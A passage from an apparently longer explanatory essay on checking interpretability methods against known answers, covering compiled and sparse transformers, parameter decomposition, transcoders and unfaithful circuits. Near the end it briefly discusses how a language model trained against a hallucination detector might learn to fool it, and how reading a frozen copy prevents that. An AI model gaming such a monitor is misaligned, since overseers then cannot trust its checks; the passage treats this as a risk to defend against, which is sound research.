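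Unfinished training may also contribute. In simulations of steel, the learned diffusivity was 24 percent too low when training started at 0.01 square millimetres per second, and the error fell to 9 percent when it started at 1. The fits to the real plates used the same training settings, so an obvious first check is to repeat them from several starting values. A second check is to fit the early and late parts of each temperature recording separately. Zhu and colleagues name sideways heat flow as an effect to account for in future work. It builds up over time, so it should make the two estimates differ.

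## Known and constrained internals in transformers

Unlike the rate at which heat spreads through a plate, the correct value of a weight in a language model can't be measured. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, MLP layers process each token separately with ordinary units, and the final list gives a probability for every possible next token.

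One can rescale and reorder a transformer's units much as in the two-unit network at the start, so its weights have no true values either. Researchers instead check an account of which parts of the network do what, and for that they need a network whose workings they already know.

### Compiled and handmade networks

The most direct way to get a transformer with known internals is to write the program first. Tracr (2023) compiles programs written in the RASP language into transformer weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that such weights are readable because of the compiler, not because of anything the model learned. If an analysis tool misreads a compiled transformer, the tool is clearly at fault, but a tool that reads one correctly could still fail on weights produced by gradient descent.

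Training may not produce the solution a person would write. *Computation in superposition* describes a handmade network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names, and a second network trained on the same task. The trained network only partly used the handmade mechanism.

### Recovering the columns of a known matrix

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained small networks whose solutions they thought they could work out, then tested whether a program could find those solutions from the weights. The networks aren't transformers, but the method doesn't depend on the architecture.

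The simplest one squeezes five inputs through two numbers and tries to restore them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, one column for each input. Since few inputs are on at once, training can get away with columns that overlap, and it often arranges them as a regular pentagon. Suppose the columns have length 1 and only the first input is on, with a value of 1. Then WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU remove the four unwanted entries and leave (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). (Longer columns and a larger negative bias would bring 0.69 up to 1.)

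Setting the other four columns to zero gives exactly the same output, so this input uses only the first column. Braun and colleagues therefore take the five separate columns as the network's true mechanisms.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights W into components. It trains them to add up to W, to be simple, and to reproduce the network's output for any input using only a few of them. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter and keeps the top k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces this step. SPD learns to predict how much each component matters, shrinks the unimportant ones by random amounts, and penalises any change in the output.

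The table compares each true column with the learned component that matches it best. Direction is the cosine of the angle between them, and length is the learned length divided by the true length, so both are 1 when the match is perfect.

| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs through 2 numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs through 10 numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

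The program had the true weights, W, because the components must add up to them, so it only had to find how to divide W. This is still a real test, because singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, can find at most two components in the smaller network, and the correct answer has five.

SPD also found the right number of parts when the researchers inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of the network. The smaller version should then have seven parts, five for the columns and two for the identity matrix. SPD could have used 20 parts for each matrix, but all except those seven shrank to almost nothing. APD failed on this network.

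### An answer key that needed correcting

Another toy network has 100 inputs and only 50 ReLU units, and has to compute x + ReLU(x) for every input. Braun and colleagues believed it did this by sharing units between functions. APD found 100 components, one per function, and each included part of the matrix leading into the units and part of the matrix leading out of them.

SPD gave the same answer for the first matrix but represented the second as a single block that the network always uses whole. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't been sure beforehand which answer was right. They chose SPD's, partly because its components matched the network's behaviour more closely, and attributed the earlier answer to a poor choice of k. This is reasonable, but it means they relied partly on SPD's results to choose the answer they were testing SPD against.

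Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, then questioned whether the network shares its units in this way. A network that doesn't share units could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. For an ignored input spread evenly between −1 and 1, the squared error averages 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network's error is lower, which had looked like evidence of sharing.

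But the network also has a direct connection from input to output through random directions that overlap slightly, so every output picks up a little of the other inputs. Bhagat and colleagues found that the whole advantage came from exploiting this leakage. The advantage shrank with less leakage and disappeared with none. When they moved a trained network to a version of the task without leakage, its error immediately rose to 0.083 or more.

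In July 2026, other researchers removed the direct connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Their network does seem to spread its 100 functions over shared units, so the test may still serve its original purpose.

The "ground truth" here was an argument about what training had probably produced, rather than a value someone had set, such as a mass of 0.8 kilograms in a simulator. The argument needed two corrections, even though the network had only one hidden layer.

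### A language model with known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) wanted known values to check against in a model that processes real sentences, so in *Sparse Transformer* they trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can pass on their output for any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight vectors, and anyone can look up which ones.

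They used this to compare two popular analysis tools. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output from the output itself, using a few vectors at a time, while a transcoder learns to predict the output from the layer's input. Both tools had the right total number of vectors and could use the right number at once.

| Tool | Normalised error in the layer's output | Average cosine with the closest learned vector |
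|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The transcoder is clearly better, but a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Even random directions would score about 0.24, because the measure takes the best of 8,192 candidates in 256 dimensions. So a tool can reproduce a layer to within 1 percent using vectors that are often far from the true ones, and one could not detect this without the reference.

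*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar failure in a small logical network with a known circuit. Transcoders that write to several layers at once can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behaviour.

The neurons in the Sparse Transformer are the true units of its arithmetic, but we need separate evidence to tell whether each one also stands for a single idea. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which passages activate them. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

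### Decomposing a model without an answer key

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied parameter decomposition to a language model whose correct decomposition is unknown. They split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 per token.

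A new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a network's parameters into pieces and checks them by removing those that supposedly don't matter for a given token. Removing all of them at once isn't strict enough, because two pieces that cancel each other could both disappear unnoticed. VPD therefore searches for the combination of partial removals that does the most damage, and trains the pieces to withstand it.

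The next table shows how well the model predicts text when different parts of it are removed. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Pieces in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
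| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

A small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, since the last improvements in loss take most of the training. The pieces are also robust only to a mild adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the predictions differ from the original model's by 0.83 in Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero for identical predictions), and after 160 steps they differ by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable, but it is hard to say how much is enough without known values to check against.

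The researchers also edited the model by hand. One piece is active on the first character of emoticons, and they changed what it writes so that the model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". This worked, with some side effects on other text. Like adding a degree to a thermometer's offset, the edit tests whether changing a part has the effect expected from its label. However, a conventional small add-on trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers had deliberately picked an easy case.

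The post announcing this work, *Interpreting language model parameters*, calls the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. That seems optimistic given the losses in the table, but the method scales much further than APD, which struggled with toy networks of more than two layers.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

A designer can restrict a model before training instead of taking it apart afterward. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), by Friedman and colleagues, was an early attempt to do this for transformers, and aimed to learn circuits resembling programs in RASP. It goes from a trained network to a program, the reverse of Tracr, which turns a program into a network.

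Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained otherwise ordinary transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread one idea over hundreds of neurons.

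The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. When the sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

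The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list of numbers. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

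A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error in the sparse model.

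The lists the model got wrong are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers predicted the error from the weights and then found it in the intact model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable, although enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it both sparser and more capable. They could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists the same limit.

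### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit may also misrepresent the model's computation. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models give smaller circuits. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled that circuit from parts with other uses.

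Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should refer to the first person named. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the next word right by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. In new sentences, both names had the same gender. The intact model was right on 81 percent of these, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that were almost always wrong on the new sentences.

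This is the problem of equivalent settings again, but with circuits instead of numbers. As with the camera on the turning arm, the remedy is to vary the conditions until the candidate circuits give different outputs.

Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which is harsher than the method Gao and colleagues used for their main results. Gao and colleagues had also checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but they can still behave differently once everything around them is frozen. Drori found one node that responded to men's names in the intact model and to women's names in the circuit.

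### What a zero leaves undecided

Making most weights zero removes some ambiguity. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. In an ordinary head, rotating the query and key channels together often leaves every output unchanged. In a sparse model, most such rotations would turn zeros into nonzero weights, so the restriction helps choose a set of axes, like the convention a₂ = 0 for the arm.

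The remaining nonzero weights in a sparse transformer have no true values, because scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The axes along which the weights are sparsest may not correspond to any human concept. A compiled transformer has specific algorithmic interpretability because its particular weights carry out a particular program, whereas a sparse transformer has it only for the circuits that someone has worked out and tested.

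Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how far individual weights can be explained. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered at most a quarter. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on new text.

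| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

One weight in the OpenAI model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A rule like this describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. Reliable rules cover a far larger share of weights in the sparse models than in the others, but about 85 percent or more of the sparse models' nonzero weights still have none. Some of those weights may have a clear purpose that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models doesn't.

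### Building structure in or guiding training

The case for restricting language models from the start resembles Rudin's case against explaining opaque models afterwards. Gao and colleagues argue that tools such as transcoders get readable circuits by hiding complicated computations inside their own approximations, so the circuit may partly reflect the tool rather than the model. A sparse model's circuit, by contrast, consists of the model's own weights. Drori's results weaken this advantage, because the search for the circuit can introduce its own errors. However, anyone can check a proposed circuit against the full model.

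Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the opposing argument that, in the long run, general methods that use growing computing power tend to beat AI systems built around researchers' own ideas about a problem. The networks with named parameters that worked best in earlier sections were built on known physics. A rigid body, for example, obeys the equations in a Lagrangian network, at least approximately. Nobody has equations like that for language, so any hand-chosen structure for a language model would be a guess, and a wrong guess would limit the model however much data it had.

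Sutton's argument applies less well to sparsity, which doesn't specify any concepts. Sparse transformers fall behind because scattered nonzero weights make poor use of computing hardware. Gao and colleagues expect that such models will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they rule out frontier models built this way. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same line of work, describes the need to pretrain a special model as a downside that the researchers accept to get clean circuits.

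Limiting active neurons may reduce accuracy much less than limiting weights. In the 35 small models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, reducing active neurons from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy by about as much as making the MLP layers 2.3 times wider would raise it. It is unknown whether this holds for models thousands of times larger.

Gao and colleagues suggest two uses that don't require a sparse frontier model. One is to train a series of sparse models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and study their circuits to learn what to look for in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception, with learned translations between their activations. In a first trial, they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much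 more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A second trial on a different task had a weaker effect.

Goodfire, the company where much of the work on parameter decomposition now takes place, proposes to guide training without fixing the model's structure. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) rejects "hard-wiring specific preconceptions into the model" and presents the company's approach as consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson. Developers would find out what each training example would teach the model, then keep only part of it. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang learns both the arithmetic and the slang. Analyzing the weight update might separate the two, so that the developer could keep only the arithmetic.

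Deleting the slang's direction from each update doesn't work, because the model learns to produce slang in another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, but so far they mostly handle fairly simple behaviours. The approach also depends on correct labels, and the failures of transcoders on networks with known answers show that a component can look right and still be wrong. If the "slang" component also carried some of the arithmetic, removing it would damage both.

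Another difficulty, which Goodfire acknowledges, is that an interpretability tool used to steer training is no longer an independent check on the result, just as a true offset included in the loss can't be used to test the learned offset. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. In its work on hallucinations, a small model that detects them supplied the reward for training the language model. This detector read a frozen copy of the language model, so the model being trained couldn't learn to fool it by changing its own activations. Goodfire reports that the detector still worked on the language model after training.
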